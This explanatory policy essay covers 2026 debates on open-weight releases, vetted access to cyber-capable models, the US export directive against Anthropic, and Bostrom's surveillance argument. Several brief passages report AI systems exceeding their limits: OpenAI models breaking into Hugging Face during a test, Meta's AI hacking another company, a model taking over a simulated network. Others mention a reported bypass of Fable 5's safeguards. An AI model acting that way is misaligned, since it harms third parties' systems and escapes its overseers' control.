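Few prominent statements from 2026 support either banning open-weight models completely or releasing them unconditionally. In July, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia both opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position because it sells the chips that people use to run such models. Self-interest explains Anthropic's position less easily, since it keeps its own models closed and might gain from a ban on competitors' open ones, though opposing a total ban doesn't commit it to much.

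Britain's AISI also accepts that open-weight models have real benefits. It thinks no current method guarantees their safety, but that developers could reduce the risk by combining several methods in training, testing and access. In the United States, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies legal protection to cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, the companies would regularly publish capable models that had passed independent risk tests. The think tank wants American alternatives to Chinese open-weight models, which it considers less secure, but it admits that few models may be both strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish.

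Independent researchers mostly ask for better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the strictest testing for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed models, and notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

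Chinese developers have changed their positions the most. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to assist cyberattacks, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. It also cites an October analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

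On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy that turns marginal risk into a rule for releases. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists the four dangers it covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each of them, DeepSeek compares a new model with the best existing ones. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains the three levels:

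- If the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish its weights after the usual safety tests.
- If it matches or exceeds that model but is below the closed frontier, it needs further analysis, stricter safeguards and approval from the company's ethics committee.
- If it matches or exceeds the closed frontier, DeepSeek will publish it only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

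DeepSeek tests the models without the safeguards of its online service, which is sensible because people who download the weights won't have those safeguards either. But the levels move as other developers publish stronger models, so a model that needs the committee's approval today may need only the usual tests once a rival has released a better one. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and staff, and invites outside experts when it thinks it needs them. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

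## Who may decide who gets access?

A company that keeps its best model closed can still let selected people use it. The choice of who gets access affects how well everyone else can defend themselves. If a bank gets a model that finds flaws in its software and a hospital doesn't, the hospital may face attackers with similar tools before it has fixed its own flaws. Companies mostly decided who got access in 2026, but the United States government intervened in June.

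### Power over other people's defences

In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit explains why such power can be objectionable even when its holder uses it kindly. On his account, one person dominates another when they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to respect the other's interests and opinions. His standard example is a slave with a gentle master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave depends on the master's goodwill and could lose it at any time.

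Pettit accepts some interference. He thinks laws interfere with people but don't dominate citizens who can control and challenge them. A gatekeeper can therefore turn applicants away without dominating them, as long as somebody can make it give good reasons.

A company might reply that it isn't interfering, since a clinic it turns away has the same computers and staff as before. Pettit doesn't usually count a failure to help as interference, but he makes an exception for a pharmacist who refuses, without good reason, to sell an urgently needed medicine. A frontier cyber model resembles the medicine if the clinic needs it soon and can't find a good substitute. If an open-weight model would meet the clinic's needs, the clinic depends much less on the company. The company also has a good reason to refuse a customer if it fears the customer will attack someone.

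Four standards help distinguish a justified gatekeeper from an arbitrary one:

- public reasons, so that people know the criteria and can argue with them
- accountability to somebody who can correct or punish the gatekeeper
- contestability, meaning that people can challenge a decision before someone who didn't make it
- equal treatment of applicants with similar needs and risks

### How the companies chose

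When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It also opened Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million of free use. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. In June it added about 150 organisations, which had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

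Starting with the makers of widely used software made sense, because a repair to an operating system protects people who never use the model. But it doesn't protect a hospital from mistakes in its own network. The launch announcement included no procedure for choosing partners and no way for excluded organisations to appeal. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the ideal place for such work in the medium term.

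Companies chosen for access also gain commercial advantages. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies now compete partly on their access to models. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so a rival that Anthropic left out could lose customers.

Anthropic also restricted what participants could tell others about the flaws they found, and later relaxed those restrictions, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. A critic quoted in the article objected that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Someone outside the programme might need such a warning and not know it existed.

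OpenAI faced a similar choice in September with GPT-6 Astra, and gave the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers that included the US government and companies protecting critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Fortune also reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, which gives the company a financial interest in whom it admits.

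Both companies have since published criteria. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers the company introduced on 6 October. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers, Blue and Red. At both companies, approved users get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main conditions | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity check, account security, description of the work | Investigating attacks, finding and checking flaws |
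| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of an established testing team, background checks | Authorised practice attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review together with the US government | Practice attacks on systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity and trust checks, suitable use | Fewer refusals on some models, but not normally on Astra |
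| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Identity and trust checks, suitable use | Fewer refusals on Astra and access to a specialised cyber model |

Anthropic's criteria are specific enough for an applicant to contest a decision. For example, a small testing firm without formal accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. By contrast, one factor OpenAI considers is "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is so broad that it could be used to justify almost any decision.

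Neither company's published guidance offers a refused applicant an independent appeal. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days and reserves "sole discretion" to withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI says that some applicants can retry their identity check, but that its support staff can't override a refusal or explain the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher complains that OpenAI repeatedly rejected him, although it had accepted a teammate and Anthropic had accepted him at once. This is one person's unverified account, but it shows why an appeal matters, since he suspected a technical fault and nobody would tell him whether he was right.

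Applicants are still not all treated equally. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, however skilled they are, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, its highest tier. It chose those members without a published procedure, and unless they go through the same review as new applicants, they will keep an advantage over equally qualified organisations that apply now.

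### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which was for the public and had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. According to News Times (2026), his letter applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

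The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models that day for all users worldwide, including Americans.

News Times reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. But Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The letter may have named a legally recognised risk without giving the facts behind it. Anthropic also complained of a lack of specific details in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

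Anthropic understood that a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the order. It replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. This argument about marginal risk is good if the facts are right, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it, and outsiders had little government evidence to compare it with.

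The order's legal basis was also unusual. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had long advised companies that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepts that there was some factual basis to fear foreign military use. But the rule that Lutnick cited concerns particular countries, and the firm calls its use against every foreign person unprecedented.

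On 26 June, a second letter allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. It also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Reddie (2026). Lutnick had judged these organisations' safeguards appropriate. Fable 5 stayed offline, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer built-in safeguards, came back first. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that the government was still wary of making the technology broadly available. Officials seem to have trusted a short list of users more than the safeguards on a public product.

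The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5, and that the company was still working with the government to restore it to other partners in the United States and abroad. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models, faster warnings about misuse and more joint research.

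The Commerce Department is more accountable than a company in one respect, because legislators and courts can challenge it. Rep. Liccardo raised questions about this new use of export controls in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the directive and that the law didn't require them to.

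These checks were too slow to help anyone who needed the models in June. The department also gave fewer public reasons than the companies do now. An applicant refused by Anthropic can at least read the criteria and send better evidence, whereas a hospital in Toronto had no way to apply to the department.

### How allies reacted

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the loss held back allies' cyber capabilities. The outage was short, but it showed allies that they depended on an American official's permission. They still depended on it after service was restored, much as Pettit's slave still depends on the master's will when the master is in a good mood.

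Woodward and Rogoyski compare the models to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and even afterwards it could deny the service in a crisis. Partly for that reason, Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe built Galileo even though most of its governments were American allies. Most countries may find a frontier model harder to build than a navigation system, because better models appear every few months and a rival has to keep spending to stay close.

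An earlier American policy at least put unequal treatment in writing. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that brought the parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got the best terms. Because the rule was public, allies in the middle tier were able to read it and object, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

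Since October 2026, selection by companies and selection by the state have become harder to separate. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. A European power company that wants this highest tier to test its own grid must therefore pass a review in which a foreign government takes part. In November, Anthropic's newest Mythos model was also open only to vetted organisations (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI had already agreed in June to release GPT-5.6 first to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

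### When calling something security changes the rules

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explain how leaders free themselves from ordinary political rules. A leader presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, and claims that it requires emergency measures. If the relevant audience agrees, the leader can do things that would normally be unacceptable. Buzan and his co-authors call the attempt a securitising move, and call it securitisation only if the audience is persuaded.

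Lutnick's letter was a securitising move, but it is hard to say who accepted it. Anthropic complied while calling the directive a misunderstanding, a customer sued, and a member of Congress asked questions. The measure took effect within hours, before anybody outside the government could judge the case for it. Securitisation theory works best when leaders need to persuade people before they act, and an official who already has broad emergency powers under the law may have to persuade hardly anyone.

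Companies also cite security to justify restrictions. Anthropic called Glasswing "an urgent attempt" to use Mythos Preview's abilities for defence, and warned of severe consequences for public safety and national security if those abilities spread. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some announcements about dangerous AI may help developers raise the enormous sums they need from investors. Even so, a company doesn't break any political rule by withholding its own product, so its warnings don't suspend anyone's legal protections as a government's can.

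Securitisation theory offers no test of whether a threat is real. Mythos Preview had already taken over a simulated company network in AISI's tests, so officials had good reason to worry about its successor. But Buzan and his co-authors generally prefer to handle problems through ordinary politics, where people can debate measures and propose alternatives. By that standard, the fact that the June controls ended within three weeks counts somewhat in their favour. However, negotiated commitments replaced them, and no new law defines when the government may impose such controls again. Anthropic had asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

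### The case for discretion

Gatekeepers have serious reasons to want to decide for themselves who gets access, and one is speed. Open-weight models may catch up within months, and a legislature could well take longer than that to write a licensing law. A programme that spent six months perfecting its criteria might start too late to protect anyone. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) similarly argues for getting advanced models to trusted defenders before attackers deploy such capabilities at scale.

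Secrecy can also be necessary. If a government explained exactly how someone got around a model's safeguards, others could copy the method. Thieves could use a public list of everyone with unrestricted access to choose targets, which may be why OpenAI wouldn't name its first testers. Detailed criteria can also help impostors, and the spies behind the GTG-1002 campaign posed as defensive testers.

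The last reason is expertise. Developers know their models better than any judge does, and intelligence agencies may know things about foreign attackers that they can't tell the developers.

These are good reasons for some discretion, but they don't justify decisions that nobody can review. An official who has to act quickly can still face a review soon afterwards. In American federal courts, for example, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within fourteen days unless the judge extends it. A similar deadline would have forced the Commerce Department to defend its directive by 26 June, the day it issued the first exemptions.

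A reviewer with security clearance could also examine evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic published detailed criteria in October, so it evidently thought the risk from impostors was manageable. The argument from expertise is weakest for the June directive, because Kessler admitted that other agencies hadn't reviewed it. Officials with relevant knowledge may have advised Lutnick informally, but without a review outsiders can't tell.

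### What the non-proliferation bargain offers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, restricts a dangerous capability with the consent of most of the states it restricts. It recognises as nuclear powers the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith.

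The treaty's bargain is openly unequal, and many members complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept their side of it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. But members without nuclear weapons know the terms and get something for accepting them. A state that wants to leave must give three months' notice and explain why. By contrast, Anthropic had to act at once on the June directive, which it received at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon.

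The treaty is most useful as a model for agreements between governments about access. The United States could guarantee allied hospitals and power companies access to the best defensive models, and promise not to withdraw it without notice except in an emergency. In return, allies could agree to vet users and investigate misuse. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated access guarantees of this general kind. Anthropic's stated aim of eventually making models like Mythos Preview safe to use at scale could serve as the equivalent of the disarmament promise. It would be more useful if Anthropic set a date, or a test that the safeguards had to pass.

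The treaty is much less useful as a method of control. Once a file has spread, inspectors can't account for every copy the way they can for uranium. They might be able to inspect the large data centres where companies train frontier models, but that would help only before a model is released or stolen. The treaty also binds only states, not the criminals most likely to misuse a cyber model.

### When the gatekeeper causes the harm

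Restricting access does not prevent harm by those who already have it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI itself controlled access to the models, and no one had evaded vetting to use them. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an August BBC report in which Meta said its AI had hacked another company.

They argue that regulators focus on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to how developers use and contain their models. Outside inspection of OpenAI's testing arrangements might have prevented the Hugging Face incident, whereas a licence requirement for foreign customers, like the one in the June directive, probably would not have.

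Gatekeepers can also hurt defenders by mistake. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue access from some individuals because of a technical fault in its verification process. The company apologised and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would get access back.

The monitoring that makes restricted access work creates another danger. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default to look for misuse. The data could include details of flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so a thief who broke into Anthropic's systems might find weaknesses in many organisations at once. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data on cloud systems they control.

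## Would prevention require watching everyone?

Anthropic can monitor only the people who use its service. It can't see someone who runs an open-weight model at home or assembles a weapon from ordinary supplies. Bostrom argues that if mass destruction ever became easy enough, governments would need preventive policing, his term for catching undeterrable actors while they are still preparing. Reliable preventive policing might require watching everyone if the danger could come from any member of the population.

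### Why milder measures might fail

Bostrom first considers four milder measures: keeping dangerous information secret, restricting materials and equipment, making culprits more likely to get caught, and assessing risks more carefully. He thinks each can help, but none works against every dangerous technology.

Secrecy laws have large gaps. The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, but it doesn't bind inventors who never apply for one. Scientists have occasionally tried to censor themselves, with little visible success. When they debated whether to publish some avian flu research, the controversy may have drawn more attention to the results than publication alone would have. Bostrom admits that the public record is biased, since nobody hears about the discoveries scientists managed to hide. But even a well-kept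 secret lasts only until someone else makes the same discovery.

Restricting materials fails when they are already widely available, as in the "easy nukes" scenario, and deterrence doesn't stop people who accept their own ruin. One laboratory's caution achieves little if less careful laboratories can do the same work, and a risk assessment prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it.

Bostrom also wants researchers to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, for example by improving disease monitoring and avoiding research into cheaper ways to enrich uranium. This could provide more time to prepare, but he doubts it would be enough if protection turned out to be much harder to invent than the weapon.

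The remaining option is preventive policing, and whether it could work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from innocent activity. Police have a fair chance of stopping a plot that needs months and unusual equipment, but much less chance of stopping one that someone can prepare in a kitchen in an afternoon.

### The High-tech Panopticon

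Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive surveillance could look like. The original Panopticon was a prison Jeremy Bentham designed so that inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them.

In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Encrypting messages would not protect a plotter, because the cameras would capture what the plotter typed.

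The system has some safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation requires them, and AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways people could use such a system.

He calculates that if watching one person for a year cost around $140, watching everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world economic output. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is hypothetical, but he thinks cheaper cameras, data storage and AI may soon make it possible. At that price, he expects the system would pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

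A government might have to build the system before it knew of any specific danger. Construction would take years, but if a laboratory published a result and a blogger then explained how anyone could use it to kill, the government might have only days or even hours of warning. Bostrom suggests that a government could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. He concedes that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch the system on. One protection would be to require several independent bodies to agree before anyone could operate it. He also argues that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a government from building a worse one in a panic.

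Bostrom thinks that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for any state to opt out of preventive policing, even a state whose constitution protects privacy. He therefore pairs such policing with much stronger global governance.

Bostrom makes a conditional argument, not a recommendation. The case for these powers is only as strong as the probability that technology will otherwise make devastation likely, and he leaves that question open. He says little about the downsides because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are minor. He claims to have found one reason for stronger surveillance, which people would have to weigh against all the reasons against it. That reason applies only to acts that nearly everyone opposes, so it does not support watching protesters or tax evaders.

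### False alarms and missed attackers

Suppose a country has 100 million adults, 100 of whom would carry out a mass attack. Its surveillance system flags 99% of those 100 people and 0.1% of everyone else, which would be remarkably accurate for software that has to infer intentions.

On average, the system flags 99 of the 100 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so about one flagged person in a thousand is an attacker. The chance that it misses at least one attacker is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

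Investigators can reduce the number of false alarms by rechecking the people the system flagged. If a second check clears 99% of the innocent people flagged, and a third clears 99% of those who remain, only about ten innocent people are left. But these checks can't find the attacker the system missed, because they cover only people it flagged. They may also wrongly clear some of the attackers it did flag. The table assumes that each later check clears 1% of the attackers who reach it.

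| Stage | Innocent people under suspicion | Attackers missed, on average | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| After a second check | 1,000 | 2 | 87% |
| After a third check | 10 | 3 | 95% |

Bostrom mentions an extreme policy of locking up anyone who, based on unreliable indicators, had more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. In this example, a person flagged by the first scan has a 0.1% chance of being an attacker, so the policy wouldn't apply yet. After the second check the chance is about 9%, so the government would imprison roughly ten innocent people for every attacker. Bostrom expects that the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if a few great cities had already been destroyed.

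The harm from missing an attacker depends on what one person can do. If each of the 100 could destroy one city, a system that stopped 99 of them would save 99 cities, and few people would fault it for missing one. If any one of them could start a pandemic that killed billions, a 63% chance of missing at least one would be intolerable. To bring that chance below 1%, the system would have to catch 99.99% of attackers.

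Bostrom's defenders could reply that the Panopticon has more than one chance to detect each attacker. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and the software has a 20% chance of detecting the preparations each day. Each attacker then has about a 0.12% chance of going undetected, and the chance that at least one of the 100 attackers goes undetected falls to about 12%. This reply is good if each day gives the software a new, independent chance. But if the preparations look just like a student's ordinary laboratory work, the software will miss them every day for the same reason.

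Continuous monitoring also keeps producing false alarms. If 0.1% of innocent people set off an alarm each day, officers would have to review 100,000 alarms a day. At ten minutes each, that would take about 2,100 officers working eight-hour shifts, which a country of this size could easily employ. The burden on the public would be heavier, since the average resident would come under suspicion about once every three years.

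### Could surveillance make catastrophe more likely?

A government that sees everything its citizens do can also stop them from resisting it. Governments have killed their own people on a scale that no lone attacker has approached. Under the Khmer Rouge, at least about a fifth of Cambodia's population died in less than four years. If the same share of the world's population died, it would exceed Bostrom's 15% threshold for the devastation of civilisation.

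Bostrom considers this danger in a note. Mass killing usually harms the ruler who orders it, because it provokes revolts and wrecks the economy. An AI police force and robot workers could remove both restraints. He replies that a ruler with such tools would also have less reason to kill, since the police could keep order without massacres and automation would create enough wealth to support everyone. The reply is plausible for a ruler who wants only power and comfort, but much less so for one who hates a minority.

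A government able to prevent disasters may not use its power for that purpose. Governments often leave problems unsolved, or pay to make them worse, when a well-organised group benefits. Many subsidise fossil fuels, for example. If a faction took over a national surveillance system, its opponents could take shelter in other countries, but they would have nowhere to flee if the system were worldwide. A world authority might also suppress inventions that threatened its position, including some that would have protected people.

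These objections are strongest against complete surveillance under a single authority, and much weaker against closer supervision of a few hundred laboratories. They also don't prove that surveillance would increase the total risk, which depends on how likely each disaster is. Bostrom thinks some extra risk of totalitarianism could be worth accepting to protect against easy mass destruction. If there were already an easily made weapon that could destroy a city, he could well be right. But there have been many tyrannies and, so far, no such weapon, which is a good reason not to build the Panopticon as a precaution.

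Surveillance could even create more attackers, if it led to the totalitarian rule that Ćirković blames for radicalising people. The added attackers would matter most when a single successful attack would be catastrophic, which is also when the case for surveillance is strongest. A system that catches 99% of attackers would let fewer through than no surveillance would, unless the number of attackers grew a hundredfold. But if their number merely doubled, from 100 to 200, the chance of missing at least one would rise from 63% to 87%.

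Ćirković presents his argument as an addition to Bostrom's, and accepts that if we are unlucky, something like the Panopticon might prove necessary. Before resorting to that, he would try to deradicalise potential attackers and to map possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in strategy games that shows what each invention leads to. He compares the mapmaker to a good car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every part in detail.

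Governments could use a good map to learn what to watch for, so that they wouldn't have to watch everything, but attackers could also use it to learn where to look. The mapmakers would face the same dilemma as Szilard in the "easy nukes" scenario, who couldn't explain the danger to his colleagues without spreading it.

Better protection might also make universal monitoring unnecessary. A government has less need to watch every amateur biologist if vaccines and air filters can stop an outbreak. Bostrom answers that protection may be impossible in some cases, perhaps including nuclear explosions, and may arrive too late in others. That is a fair reason not to rely on protection alone. But universal surveillance can fail too, and it does much more harm than air filters if it turns out to be unnecessary.

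### Can government stay limited?

Nielsen is also reluctant to accept Bostrom's solution, which he sums up as being saved from destruction only to live under Big Brother. But he wonders whether people could design surveillance that increased liberty. He is surprised that Apple, Google, Microsoft and America's National Security Agency seem to have done so little harm to individuals, given how much they know. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen.

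Nielsen suggests working towards "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect people's freedoms and privacy while detecting catastrophic threats. He sees plenty of room for improvement, because most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight and no effective competition, and they rarely divide the work among organisations with different motives. So far the proposal is an aim without a design. The comparison with Apple is also weaker than it looks, because Apple can't imprison anybody, as Nielsen acknowledges, and it has to answer to courts and journalists that a surveillance state might control.

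The political scientist Daniel Deudney has long studied how to protect people without giving a ruler unlimited power. He coined the word "omniviolence" for what can happen as destructive technologies spread. Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019) explains that the ratio of killers to killed is falling, so fewer people can kill more. Deudney examined the consequences for constitutional government in his chapter "Omniviolence, Arms Control, and Limited Government" in *The Limits of Constitutional Democracy* (2010, edited by Tulis and Macedo).

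In his earlier book *Bounding Power*, Deudney argues that security means avoiding both anarchy, where nobody restrains people from attacking one another, and the opposite extreme, hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. By this standard, the Panopticon escapes the dangers of anarchy by going most of the way to hierarchy. Hobbes thought people should accept a nearly unlimited sovereign to escape war. Deudney instead draws on a republican tradition in which the parties restrain one another, and which he thinks culminated in the founding of the United States.

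In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig contrasts Deudney with a "Weberian" school that thinks preventing nuclear war requires an authoritative world state. Deudney's alternative relies on mutual restraint, internal balances of power and strong arms control institutions. Luis Cabrera's interview with him mentions one possible arrangement, in which a global agency would hold part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons, so that neither the agency nor any government could fire the weapons alone.

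Arms control of this kind can help keep government limited at home, because a state that has locked up its plutonium doesn't need to search every house for it. Omniviolence may leave nothing to lock up, since a laptop has no launch codes for an agency to share. Deudney's approach therefore works best where attackers still need something scarce that a few suppliers control.

### Watching the supply points

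Bostrom also thinks it might be prudent to start with partial measures of this sort. He suggests tracking key biological materials and equipment, checking customers more strictly, and vetting staff in certain laboratories. He would rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order than let anyone buy a machine to make it. He doubts that the benefits of amateur genetic engineering, such as house plants that glow in the dark, are worth giving so many people the ability to misuse it.

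Watching a supply point greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose the 100 attackers all need a product that only 100,000 people buy. With the same error rates as before, the seller flags 99 attackers and about 100 innocent customers. About half of the people flagged are now attackers, and nobody has to watch the other 99.9 million adults. But if ten of the attackers find another source, about eleven get through instead of one.

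Using several supply points can make up for some of this. Suppose an attacker has to get past three, and each misses 10% of attackers. If their errors are independent, only one attacker in a thousand gets past all three, and the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 10%. Extra checks help here because each can catch people the others missed, whereas later checks in the Panopticon example could only clear people already under suspicion. However, the errors won't be fully independent, because a respected scientist with a plausible project may get past all three.

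| Supply point | What it can miss | Law at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA made to order | Sales by companies that don't screen, DNA that people make themselves, dangers the software doesn't recognise | No general duty to screen in the United States or Britain, compulsory checks proposed in the EU |
| Checks on customers and staff | Trusted insiders, purchases in countries with weaker rules | Compulsory for American laboratories that hold listed pathogens, patchy for ordinary equipment |
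| AI services | Open-weight models on private computers, users who disguise their purpose | Duties to manage or report serious risks in the EU and California, but no general duty to vet every user |

DNA synthesis companies can screen orders by comparing each one with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and checking who is buying. Many large companies do this voluntarily. In 2024 the United States government adopted a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for the checks and may lose impatient customers to sellers that skip them. A legal requirement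 removes that disadvantage only within the countries that adopt it.

Background checks are the oldest of these measures. American institutions that handle certain dangerous pathogens must assess staff before giving them access, and federal agencies also vet them. Bostrom sees two weaknesses. Attackers can look for a country with laxer rules, and the checks still focus on access to physical samples, although information and technology are increasingly the main concern. Insiders are also hard to catch. Bruce Ivins, whom the American authorities blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001, worked in a government biodefence laboratory.

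AI companies can detect misuse better than a seller who sees only a single order, because they can watch for it over weeks. Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 campaign this way. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Neither law requires companies to check every user's identity. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, monitoring a closed model restricts access to its most dangerous abilities for only about that long.

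Monitoring a popular AI service also brings back the problem of false alarms. If 500 million people use the service and the company wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it will have to investigate 500,000 innocent people after scanning the private questions of all 500 million. Companies can avoid much of this by closely monitoring only the functions that attackers most want, as Anthropic and OpenAI do when they vet users for advanced security work. If a company vets a few thousand security testers, a person can review each one.

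## Can societies make attacks less damaging instead?

Some attackers will get past any laboratory, DNA seller or AI company that tries to deny them the means. A society can still make their attacks fail, or limit the harm when they succeed, just as good construction protects Baldwin's town on a fault line. Resilience is a society's capacity to resist, absorb and recover from attacks, and several writers on AI and biology want security to rest mainly on it.

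Governments try to limit climate change by cutting emissions and to limit its damage by building sea walls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same division to AI. It defines "adaptation" as reducing harm without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread. Similarly, speed limits and safety campaigns in Britain helped reduce pedestrian deaths without a ban on cars.

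Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will matter more as AI gets cheaper to train, because governments would otherwise have to supervise ever smaller developers, and perhaps one day individual citizens. Adaptation also interferes less with good uses. Removing virology from a model makes it less useful to terrorists, but also to students and vaccine researchers, while better ventilation doesn't hinder research.

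### One attack, three chances to limit it

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to damage into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI models act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three through avoidance, defence and remedy.

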